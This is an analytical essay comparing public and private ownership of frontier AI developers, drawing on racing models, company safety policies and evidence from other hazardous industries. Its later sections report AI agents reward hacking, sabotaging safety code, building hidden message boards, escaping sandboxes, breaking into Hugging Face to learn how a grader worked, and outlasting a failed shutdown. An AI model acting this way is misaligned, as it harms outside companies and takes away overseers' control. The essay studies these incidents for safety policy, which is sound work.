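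A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money in return for a capped profit. It said that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, which donors were not going to provide. The non-profit could have stayed small and studied other people's models, but it accepted investors because it wanted to remain at the frontier. In this case, rivalry led to the profit motive. Public funding would remove this source of commercial pressure, but only for as long as the government kept paying whatever it cost to keep up.

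After the change, several employees, many of whom had worked on safety, left in 2021 over "cultural and strategic shifts", according to Fortune (2023), and some of them founded Anthropic. A disagreement largely about the mission thus added another developer to the race. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he returned within five days. By then the non-profit had legal control over a business that it could not easily direct against the wishes of its staff and its main funder.

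The cuts in OpenAI's testing time fit the racing model well, since the model predicts that a developer will test less as its lead shrinks. OpenAI was far ahead when it tested GPT-4, and Google and Anthropic had caught up by the time it hurried the tests of later models. But OpenAI's revenue and its obligations to investors grew over the same years, so its history doesn't clearly show whether the race or profit caused the cuts.

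### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies let them change their safeguards in response to what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards that each one requires. The April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since it would be adding little to the risk, and would then press the US government to regulate.

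Neither exception mentions revenue, but this is weak evidence against profit as a cause, because no company would publish a rule that let it relax its safeguards when sales were poor. The reasoning behind the exceptions, however, does not depend on profit. A government laboratory could adopt either of them unchanged, and a defence ministry might find the reasoning especially persuasive.

The reasoning is sound for some dangers. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little danger. The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment, because a second model that evades its developer's control is a new danger regardless of what the first one does. And if every developer has such a clause, a single release by the least careful one can loosen everyone's safeguards.

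The clauses may not last in this form. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly. But if Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing correctly, the dependence on rivals remains.

### Two pauses under commercial pressure

Neither explanation easily accounts for OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026, when it slowed down on its own despite having investors, customers and strong rivals. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. Its own framework then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

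OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It moved risky work into more isolated computer systems and began monitoring far more of its training. The monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research.

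OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating the most capable models. The pause came after AI agents had exceeded their instructions. During it, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

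OpenAI had customers waiting. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September the company was so short of computing power that it closed its $200 plan to new subscribers. So neither theory is true in its strong form, which holds that a company under such pressure never stops.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. The pauses followed visible incidents, resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and AI executives were due at the White House the day after OpenAI announced the delay. A company protecting its reputation might well pause in these circumstances, just as it might pull a faulty product. The pauses were also short. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, about a month after it first raised the alarm about the model. A pause of eleven days or two weeks uses up only a small part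 of a lead, so these cases give little idea of what the company would do if the safeguards took a year.

Anthropic's behaviour offers a rough way to separate the profit motive from the race between developers. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind all developers. If Anthropic simply wanted to sell sooner, it would not welcome a long compulsory wait either. A company that mainly fears being overtaken would accept a short wait on its own and ask for a longer one that also binds its competitors. However, Anthropic gives up little by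 proposing such a law unless Congress passes it.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh, citing a Reuters report, writes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news that included it. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that shareholders will punish any caution.

OpenAI blames competition. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports its argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. Its leaders want the industry to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This explanation deserves some scepticism, because it is more comfortable for a company to blame its rivals than its investors, but OpenAI's actions are mostly consistent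 with its words.

### A public project that sped up

The Human Genome Project is a better test of racing without a profit motive. The US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of it, and its scientists put their data online for anyone to use. *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (Coral, 2024) recommends it as a model for directing a revolutionary technology towards public benefit.

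The public Human Genome Project started in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, that would read the human genome within three years. That September the leaders of the public project moved their finish date up to 2003 and added the goal of a rough "working draft" by the end of 2001. Six months later they moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000.

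So a public body with no product to sell brought its schedule forward by two years and put out an incomplete version first, partly because of its mission. The public scientists wanted the data to be free, and they minded losing because they feared that Celera would patent genes and charge for access to the sequence. Their public purpose was therefore the source of what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to a rival.

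The case is limited evidence about safety. Sequencing machines were improving quickly in those years, so the project would probably have sped up somewhat even without Celera. It also completed the full sequence to its usual standard of accuracy in April 2003, so the haste did no lasting damage. Gaps in a draft genome don't hurt anyone, so the project's leaders never had to choose between beating Celera and preventing an accident.

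### Slowing the race without changing the owner

If racing causes much of the harm, governments have remedies other than public ownership. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the western developers into one, argues that regulation could moderate the race between them. For example, suppose a law in Armstrong and colleagues' model sets a minimum safety level of 0.5 for both teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can now choose 0.7, because the other team would have to go below the legal minimum to overtake it. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%, even though the teams are as hostile as before and still owned by shareholders. The law has to be enforceable and bind both teams, because a minimum that binds only one would let the other win.

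*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, suggests one possible minimum: developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Han and colleagues examined penalties and rewards in a race that takes many rounds. In each round a team either pays for precautions or skips them and moves faster, and the winner collects a large prize. If skipping precautions makes a team *v* times as fast, then at disaster risks between 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*) the teams would all do better by being careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. When carelessness doubles a team's speed, that range runs from 50% to about 83%. The model includes only a disaster's harm to the team that caused it, so the public would want caution at far lower risks.

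In that range, careful teams could make the race safer by slowing careless ones, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. Strong enough sanctions worked even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. Han and colleagues warn that punishment can also suppress innovation where the risk is worth taking. Rewards that speed up careful teams avoid this problem, and a government could offer them, perhaps as computing power, without owning any of the developers.

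Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, as Altman suggested to his staff in September. But Felstead points out that courts might treat an agreement between rivals to restrict what they produce as an illegal cartel under competition law, and that this possibility alone may discourage companies from making one. A single public developer would avoid this problem because it could postpone a model without anyone else's consent. But Congress could also solve it by exempting safety agreements from competition law.

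Rivalry sometimes helps safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the most careful. Forethought lists several ways this can happen: rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. There are examples of the first two. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and on 30 November 2026 Altman called for limits on superintelligence hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. This last incentive, customer demand, is weak because customers can't see most catastrophic risks and often prefer a model that flatters them. A monopoly would lose all these benefits, including outside experts with a motive to expose its mistakes.

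### One national project and the race with China

A national monopoly would end most of the racing inside the country, though teams within the project might still compete. Its effect on foreign rivals is harder to predict. Forethought reasons that a larger American lead over China would give the United States more time to spend on safety. Pooling all the western chips in one project could lengthen the lead. However, China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the American models or even blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. The project might also be slower than the companies it replaced, because of bureaucracy and because fewer teams would be trying out ideas.

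The racing model can illustrate how a merger might change the risk if enmity can differ between rivals, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues mention but don't work out. The leader's safety level is then the lowest value of *L*/*e* for any of its rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading American company is 0.2 ahead of a domestic rival, with an enmity of 0.5, and 0.5 ahead of a Chinese one, with an enmity of 1. The domestic rival limits the leader's safety level to 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Merging the two American companies leaves only the Chinese limit of 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%. If the pooled chips extend the lead to 0.7, the risk falls to 30%. If China responds with its own project and narrows the lead to 0.3, the risk rises to 70%, which is higher than before the merger.

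Forethought tentatively guesses that the race with China would intensify, and that centralisation would do more harm than good overall, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. The formula also leaves out a political difficulty. A government would probably justify the project to voters as a way to beat China, so an official who later wanted to pause it for six months would have to argue against the reason the project exists, even if it had a comfortable lead. Brundage's international version would avoid this if China joined, because the most important rival would then be part of the project.

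## Are publicly owned operators safer in other hazardous industries?

No public body runs a frontier AI developer, so there is no public safety record to compare with those of private companies. In other industries, public and private operators both run power stations, hospitals, waterworks and nursing homes, usually under the same safety law, and some of these facilities have changed owners. The best studies follow many operators over several years and adjust for differences other than ownership, such as the size of a plant or the health of patients. Most of them count fairly common failures, such as a missed water test, because disasters are too rare to compare.

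### Nuclear reactors before and after a sale

For decades, utilities owned the commercial reactors in the United States, and regulators set electricity prices to cover the utilities' costs plus a return. When many states opened their electricity markets to competition around 2000, the utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent producers, whose revenue depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety.

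*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) measured the change in the sold reactors' safety records after the sale and subtracted the change at the unsold reactors over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected every reactor. Safety at the sold reactors had, if anything, improved. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned shutdowns or power changes caused by a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. The size of these effects is uncertain because such events are rare. Still, safety did not appear to worsen even though the sold reactors were generating much more electricity, which might have led to more accidents.

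In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) attributes the result to the cost of an outage. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so in a competitive market each day of operation earned its owner a large profit. An incident that shut the reactor down cost the owner that profit as well as the repairs, while a utility whose regulated prices covered its costs would have lost less from the same shutdown.

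The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and method, and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a published *Comment* (2019). Neither Hausman's analysis nor theirs found that safety got worse.

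Most of the sellers already had shareholders, so the sales strengthened an existing profit motive and did not test state against private ownership. This is the main weakness of the evidence on public ownership. The American result may also not hold elsewhere. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) extended the research on reactor reliability worldwide and found that the effects of market reform varied widely by country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

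Regulators and an industry body also oversaw these reactors. Hausman stresses that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found that plants with more experienced inspectors scored slightly better in emergency training. Wolak and Taylor also credit a non-profit body the industry set up to monitor its members.

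### Waterworks, power plants and hospitals

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how well public and private operators complied with two US environmental laws. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and almost 90% of the water utilities. The comparison adjusted for state, year, earlier violations, local incomes and features of each site, such as whether a utility used groundwater.

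| Outcome | Public operators compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks clean-air rules during the year | 9% more likely |
| Power plant or hospital becomes a high-priority violator | 20% more likely |
| Health violations at a water utility | 14% more |
| Testing and reporting violations at a water utility | 29% more |
| Power plant or hospital pays a fine after a violation | 20% less likely |

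The absolute differences are small. Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a given year, so the 20% difference amounts to roughly one extra violator per hundred sites. The gap in testing and reporting is probably the most informative, because a missed test is a management failure, whereas dirty water can come from the river a utility draws on.

The study's main weakness is that public operators may have harder jobs in ways the data don't capture. A public hospital, for example, often treats patients whom nobody else will. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, from incinerators to smelters, the difference between public and private sites was no longer statistically significant. Regulators also took formal action against public water utilities slightly less often, but that gap could be due to chance.

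### When a government has to punish itself

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by comparing the cost of obeying a rule with the expected cost of breaking it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a water utility needs a $1 million filter and that the fine for going without it is $3 million. A private utility that goes without has a 25% chance of paying the fine, which is an expected cost of $750,000, and would lose another $500,000 on average because investors dislike violations. The total is $1.25 million, so it buys the filter. A city utility has a 20% chance of paying the fine and has no investors, so its expected cost is $600,000 and it goes without. The city's managers may also find the filter harder to pay for, because they have to persuade elected officials to raise water bills.

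Regulators have reasons to be lenient with public operators. When a regulator fines a city, the money comes from the people the regulator is supposed to protect. The regulator also can't credibly threaten to close a town's only waterworks, and as Konisky and Teodoro point out, the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Public agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over the harm that its Tellico Dam would do to an endangered species, and then won an exemption from Congress. In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

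Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, call the Department of Energy's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problems in the country. Many of these publicly owned sites made material for nuclear weapons, and for decades the agency responsible for production also oversaw safety, largely in secret. Congress recognised a similar conflict between production and safety in civilian nuclear power, and in 1974 it split the Atomic Energy Commission into one agency to develop nuclear power and another to regulate its safety (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). The weapons plants went to the development agency and stayed largely outside the new regulator's authority.

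This doesn't prove that selling public utilities would make them safer. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warns that privatisation can reduce accountability and suggests giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

### Nursing homes

The evidence against profit is strongest in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied American homes bought by private equity funds, which typically buy companies with borrowed money and aim to resell them at a profit within a few years. The data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that funds bought. They also covered 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people.

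Gupta and colleagues compared the same homes before and after a fund bought them. Deaths during the stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which hid some of the harm. To correct for this, the researchers used the distance between each patient's address and the nearest homes. People tend to choose a home nearby, and living near a fund-owned home should be unrelated to how ill they are. With this correction, going to a fund-owned home raised the risk of death by 11%.

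Ordinary cost-cutting is the likely cause. After a fund bought a home, nursing assistants, who wash patients and help them move around, spent 3% fewer hours per patient. Patients became less mobile and reported more pain. The homes' interest payments more than tripled. However, the homes also hired more registered nurses, who handle medical treatment, and the sickest patients fared no worse. The study's main weakness is that the funds chose which homes to buy, and Gupta and colleagues could only partly adjust for that.

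A separate study of long-stay residents supports the finding. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* (Braun, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared 302 homes that funds had bought with 9,562 other for-profit homes. Residents of the fund-owned homes had more emergency visits and hospital stays for conditions that good routine care can usually manage. In primary care, however, *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* reports that preventable hospital admissions did not change after funds bought doctors' practices.

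Both nursing-home studies compare one kind of for-profit owner with another. The best recent evidence on public homes comes from Australia. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* (Rahja, Davies and colleagues, 2026) followed 205,079 people through their first year in a home, matching residents of different kinds of homes by age, illnesses, medicines and earlier hospital stays. Residents of government homes were about as likely to die as residents of for-profit homes, but they had 21% fewer unplanned hospital stays in the cities and 35% fewer in the areas just beyond them. Government homes may have cared for residents better, or their staff may have been slower to send residents to hospital. The study did not adjust for staffing, and only 4.4% of the residents lived in government homes.

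Homes run by private charities had the lowest death rates. In the cities, residents of for-profit homes were 13% more likely to die than residents of not-for-profit homes. Just outside the cities, the risk compared with not-for-profit homes was 17% higher in for-profit homes and 20% higher in government homes. Research elsewhere also favours charities over companies. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* describes a review of 82 studies, which found that non-profit homes had more or better-qualified staff and fewer pressure sores. Charities may do well because they have a mission and no shareholders, and because a regulator can fine or close them without punishing another part of the government, though none of these studies tested that explanation.

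Evidence from Swedish nursing homes complicates the case against profit. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* (Winblad, Blomqvist and Karlsson, 2017) compared 2,710 homes in a single year. Public homes had more staff, while private homes more often reviewed residents' medicines and checked their risk of falling. The researchers found no significant differences between homes run by charities, ordinary companies and private equity funds. They measured staffing and procedures but not deaths.

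*Privatization and Quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) examined deaths in almost all of Sweden's 290 municipalities between 1990 and 2009, a period when about a third of them opened elderly care to private providers. The researchers compared the change in deaths among people over 70 with the change among people in their sixties, who seldom live in nursing homes, and then compared municipalities that allowed private providers with those that didn't. Deaths among the older group fell by 1.7% where private providers could compete. But competition and private ownership arrived together, and public homes may have improved because they had new rivals, so the study can't show whether competition or private ownership reduced deaths.

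### Why profit helps in one industry and harms in another

The reactor sales and the private equity purchases both strengthened the profit motive, but the reactors became no less safe while the nursing homes became deadlier. Bergman and colleagues describe a theory by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny that helps explain the difference. A private owner keeps the money from any improvement or saving, so it works harder than a public manager at both. Customers benefit if a contract can specify the quality they need. If it can't, the owner may save money by lowering quality in ways the contract can't prevent. According to the theory, public provision is therefore better where cutting costs does serious damage and there is little room for useful innovation.

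Winblad and colleagues add, drawing on Shleifer's work, that the temptation to cut quality is greatest when competition is limited, customers choose badly and a bad reputation does a provider little harm. American nursing homes nearly meet all three conditions. Many patients are too ill to compare homes, published ratings hardly affect their choices, and the government pays most of the bill. A home can therefore cut nursing assistants' hours to save on wages and still keep its beds full.

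A reactor's owner can also save money on maintenance, but loses income if a malfunction shuts the reactor down. The threat of such losses protects the public only while they are large compared with everyone else's. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell note that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 could have cost the utility more than it cost the public, whereas the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 did enormous damage far beyond the plant. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, so the absence of shareholders did not prevent that accident.

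This account fits most of the results, but it was made after the fact to explain a handful of studies. The fall in deaths in Sweden fits it only if competition made up for the difficulty of judging care. Public ownership could still cause harm of its own under this account, as it may in the waterworks, where regulators are reluctant to punish another public body.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

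AI customers, like nursing-home patients, are poor judges of some kinds of safety, notably protection against flattery and catastrophic misuse. The computing power OpenAI used for monitoring in 2026 also suggests that safety work is expensive enough for a company to save money by cutting it. For these dangers, the evidence from nursing homes is a better guide than the evidence from reactors, and it suggests that a stronger profit motive would do harm.

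The reactor comparison fits accidents inside a developer better than misuse by outsiders. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 was like a temporary reactor shutdown, and a company that expects such stoppages has a commercial reason to prevent them. But if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer's servers keep running and its other customers keep paying. Hausman's explanation also depends on inspectors being able to close a reactor, and no inspector can close down a frontier model because the United States does not license them.

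A public AI developer would be even harder to punish than a public waterworks. If a national monopoly broke the rules, the government would have no other developer to turn to, and any shutdown would hurt the ministries that relied on its models. Bernie Sanders's plan for half-public companies would create a milder version of the problem, since fining one of them $1 billion would cost the public fund about $500 million.

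A public developer would lose less than a company by delaying a model, but Konisky and Teodoro's argument suggests that this advantage is limited. The developer would still have to ask politicians for money for extra testers and computing power, so it might be willing to postpone a model but slow to buy better safeguards.

None of these industries closely resembles frontier AI. A waterworks does much the same work every day, and inspectors know which substances to test for. Reactor inspectors have decades of minor failures to learn from, but Hausman still has to assume that plants with fewer minor failures are less likely to have a catastrophe. For AI, nobody knows which small failures predict a large one, so a developer could have an excellent record on existing measures and still be building something dangerous. The studies also leave out racing, because nursing homes and water utilities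 don't fear that a foreign rival will develop a technology before they do.

The evidence on self-regulation is easier to apply to AI because it concerns officials and penalties more than technology. But the studies report averages over thousands of organisations, and a national AI monopoly would be only one. Public water utilities had more health violations on average, but at least 85% of all the utilities had none in a typical year, so ownership would have been a poor predictor of whether a particular utility's water was safe.

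## Which risks would remain in a developer with no customers?

A frontier model can do damage before it has served anyone, because its developer first has to train, test and store it. In a nursing home or a waterworks, by contrast, most of what can go wrong happens to the people it serves. An extreme case would be a developer that ran on public money, sold nothing, and let only its own staff and selected officials use its models. The table compares its risks with those of a company that trains its models in the same way.

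| Risk | Likely change without customers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harms from engagement | Much lower | The developer doesn't need the public to keep coming back |
| Rushed launches | Lower | There is no product date, though rivals and politicians can still create deadlines |
| Misuse by outside users | Much lower | Outsiders have no access unless the model leaks |
| Misalignment from training | About the same | The training signals have the same flaws |
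| Accidents in testing and internal use | About the same, possibly higher | All the work with the model happens inside the organisation |
| Theft of weights | Unclear | Security could be better, but the target is more valuable |
| Misuse by the owner | Higher | Fewer outsiders can notice it or resist it |

### Risks that come with customers

A developer with no customers would have no commercial reason to maximise how often users return, so the cause of the GPT-4o affair would largely disappear. Flattery would probably survive in a milder form, because developers also train models on ratings from paid staff, and officials may well prefer answers that praise their plans. But the public developer could correct this without losing income, and a flattering model would reach far fewer people.

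Rushed launches would also become less common because there would be fewer launches. Staff would still start using new models for their own work, however, and competition from a close foreign rival could make them start sooner. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of how a US government project could reduce its risks, warns that a catastrophe could begin during training or internal use. A project with no public launch would still have to test for that risk.

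Having no customers would most clearly reduce misuse by outsiders. A criminal without an account can't ask the model for help with a cyberattack, and a competitor can't distil a model whose outputs it never sees. A company that sells access has to block dangerous requests without blocking too many honest ones. In June 2026, for example, the US government made Anthropic suspend its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Anthropic re-released it two weeks later with a new safeguard that, by the company's own account, also rejects some harmless requests. A public developer could avoid that compromise by serving nobody, but honest users would then lose access to the model entirely. Serving nobody would also prevent little misuse if criminals could get a similar model elsewhere.

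### Why misalignment does not need a profit motive

In reinforcement learning, a model's score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Suppose a model is asked to repair some software and is scored on whether the software passes a set of tests. The model can get full marks by repairing the software or by tampering with the tests, and training strengthens whichever behaviour earned the high score. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

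Training is more likely to reinforce cheating when tasks are very hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model makes 1,000 attempts at a nearly impossible task. It works honestly in 990 of them and succeeds in one. It tries to cheat in the other ten and succeeds in eight. Cheating makes up 1% of the attempts but eight of the nine successes, so training on the successes will make it much more common. This calculation is the same whether shareholders or taxpayers fund the developer.

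Models also carry habits from training into situations that the training tasks didn't cover (generalisation). Developers rely on this because no set of tasks covers everything, but they can't choose exactly which habits carry over. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

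When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. So the wider misbehaviour depended on what the model had learned to associate with cheating, which a developer could easily fail to anticipate. MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks with known loopholes, so their result shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does.

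Commercial incentives still affect the amount and kind of misalignment. Training on customers' ratings produces flattery, and customers who pay for agents that finish long jobs give a company a reason to reward persistence. A public developer might spend longer finding and fixing training tasks with loopholes. But it would presumably want capable agents too, for research or defence, and it would have to train them with imperfect scores.

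### The escape in July 2026

In the summer of 2026, misalignment of this kind led to an attack on an outside company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May, when OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. The models worked as agents, with each copy carrying out a task by itself using tools such as code and files. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. In many of these runs, OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software.

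On 12 May an agent left a note in that service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents gradually turned the service into a message board, and on 26 May one of them used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not learn how significant it was.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the software service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed.

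By 8 July the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. On 10 July an agent found login details for Hugging Face that users had left exposed online. Over the next two days, agents broke into the servers of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. They then went back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers.

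An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks properly. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

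Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and did not take part. One wrote that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. OpenAI found the agents only on 19 July, after an alert, and publicly accepted responsibility two days later.

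OpenAI's findings closely match the general explanation of misalignment. During a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly searched their environment for hidden files and scoring code, and training rewarded this. OpenAI also believes that the secret messages began as generalisation. It had trained models to work in teams, and some found ways to communicate even when it had not given them tools to do so.

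Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that systems it was testing had broken into three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It later paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in testing (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). METR had already recorded dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies (The Decoder).

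### The failed shutdown in September

On 20 September another research model got out despite the precautions OpenAI had added in August, though it did much less. It was training on a web-search task, and OpenAI had meant to give it only an offline copy of the web. The model found a gap in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot for help with a research question.

OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)). OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe enough to proceed. The company admitted that it had assumed in the safety case that the model could not reach the live internet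 (quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)).

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), this escape led OpenAI to pause training, and any use of its most capable models with tools, for 11 days until 1 October. OpenAI planned to start a new run instead of continuing to train the model that had escaped. The model harmed nobody by asking a chatbot a question, but a more dangerous model would have had the same two and a half hours.

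### Would a public laboratory have contained the agents?

Neither escape depended on the developer having customers. The model that led the July attack was never going to be a product, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part. OpenAI doesn't mention a launch deadline in its account of the attack. That doesn't rule out commercial haste, but a public laboratory could have made all the same mistakes.

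A public developer might have made fewer of these mistakes. Experts told Axios that the incidents came from preventable weaknesses in the test environments (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, points out that such plants often physically disconnect critical computers from the internet. She told Booth, in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), that OpenAI's sandboxes were never truly sealed, because they could connect to a service for downloading software. A public developer as strict as a nuclear regulator might have insisted on physically disconnecting its test computers. But disconnected computers are slower to work with, so it would also have to resist complaints from its own researchers.

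OpenAI's later tests suggest that ordinary precautions could have helped a great deal. When it gave the models the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. The monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI already had strong protections in its products but had not applied them to these tests.

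This supports the case against commercial incentives to some extent, because the company had protected what customers saw better than what they didn't. But it had built many of those protections because it had customers, and a developer without any would have to pay for them only to protect itself and strangers. Some of the difference in protection was also deliberate. Developers remove certain safeguards in cybersecurity tests to learn what a model can do if it doesn't refuse, and a public developer would need to know that too.

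Some experts also dispute the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent did what OpenAI had asked and cheated. That makes the incident easier to explain, but it is still almost as relevant to ownership. A government's agents will also have tests to pass, and an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test is dangerous even if it isn't rebelling.

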